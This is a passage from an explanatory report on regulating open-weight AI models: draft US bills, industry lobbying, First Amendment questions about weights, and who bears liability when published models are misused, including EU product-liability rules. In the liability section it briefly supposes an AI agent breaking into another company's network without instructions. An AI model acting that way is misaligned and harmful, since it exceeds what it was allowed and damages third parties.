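| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |

The differences matter more for open weights than for hosted models. MONITOR would require approval before release, while the developer still has the only copy. SAFE would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the recent pace of releases, developers could publish several generations of open-weight models in that time.

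In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Overriding state laws could end California's publication requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes another draft, the Great American AI Act, that would put similar publication requirements into federal law. Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

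Industry is still lobbying. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying they benefit businesses in many sectors, partly by lowering costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

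Any law that requires permission to publish weights may also be challenged under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the amendment covers source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to classify, since no person writes them and nobody can read them as an explanation of anything. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats whether the amendment covers weights as an open question, and recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system regardless. Research papers have the strongest claim to protection, so a government would probably find it easier to restrict a weight file than a description of how to train the model.

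### Who pays when someone misuses a published artefact?

If a criminal uses downloaded weights to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the loss first. They can sue the criminal, but he may never be found or may be unable to pay. To recover from the developer under ordinary American negligence law, they would have to show that the developer was careless, that its carelessness caused the harm, and that the criminal's deliberate act did not break the link between the two. It is far from clear how courts will apply these rules to published weights. A licence that disclaims liability, as the MIT licence does, may protect the developer against claims from people who accepted it, but the hospital in this example did not accept the licence.

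Victims in the EU will also be able to claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. They will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product can still be liable, so part of the risk moves from the developer who published the weights to the business that used them. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would help the patients but not the hospital.

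In the United States, SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule fits cases where an AI agent breaks into another company's network without instructions, but it fits less well when a criminal directs the attack.

Strict liability could prevent useful releases by making developers pay for all the harm. In the earlier invented example, publishing a model caused $2 million a year in expected harm and saved its users $3 million. A developer that gave the weights away would have to pay for the harm but would receive none of the savings. If it withheld the model, it would owe nothing, because nobody can sue over benefits they never received. It would therefore withhold the model, and the public would lose $1 million a year overall.

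Having no liability causes the opposite problem. Suppose the developer could halve the harm, saving victims $1 million, by spending $500,000 a year on filtering its training data and testing the model. If it pays for none of the harm, it has no financial reason to do this. Under a negligence rule, it would have to pay for the resulting harm if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it would prevent. The developer would then take the precaution and publish.

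The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour protects people from legal claims if they meet set conditions, so its effect depends on how demanding those conditions are. Requiring independent worst-case testing would give developers a strong reason to test, whereas requiring only a published model card would mostly shift the losses from misuse onto its victims.

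Liability works badly for the largest disasters. In the earlier example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster came to $10 million in expected harm. A developer worth $5 billion cannot pay more than it has, so its expected loss is only $500,000, even if the courts hold it fully responsible. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the gap, as it does for nuclear power stations, but victims and taxpayers would probably still bear most of the cost.
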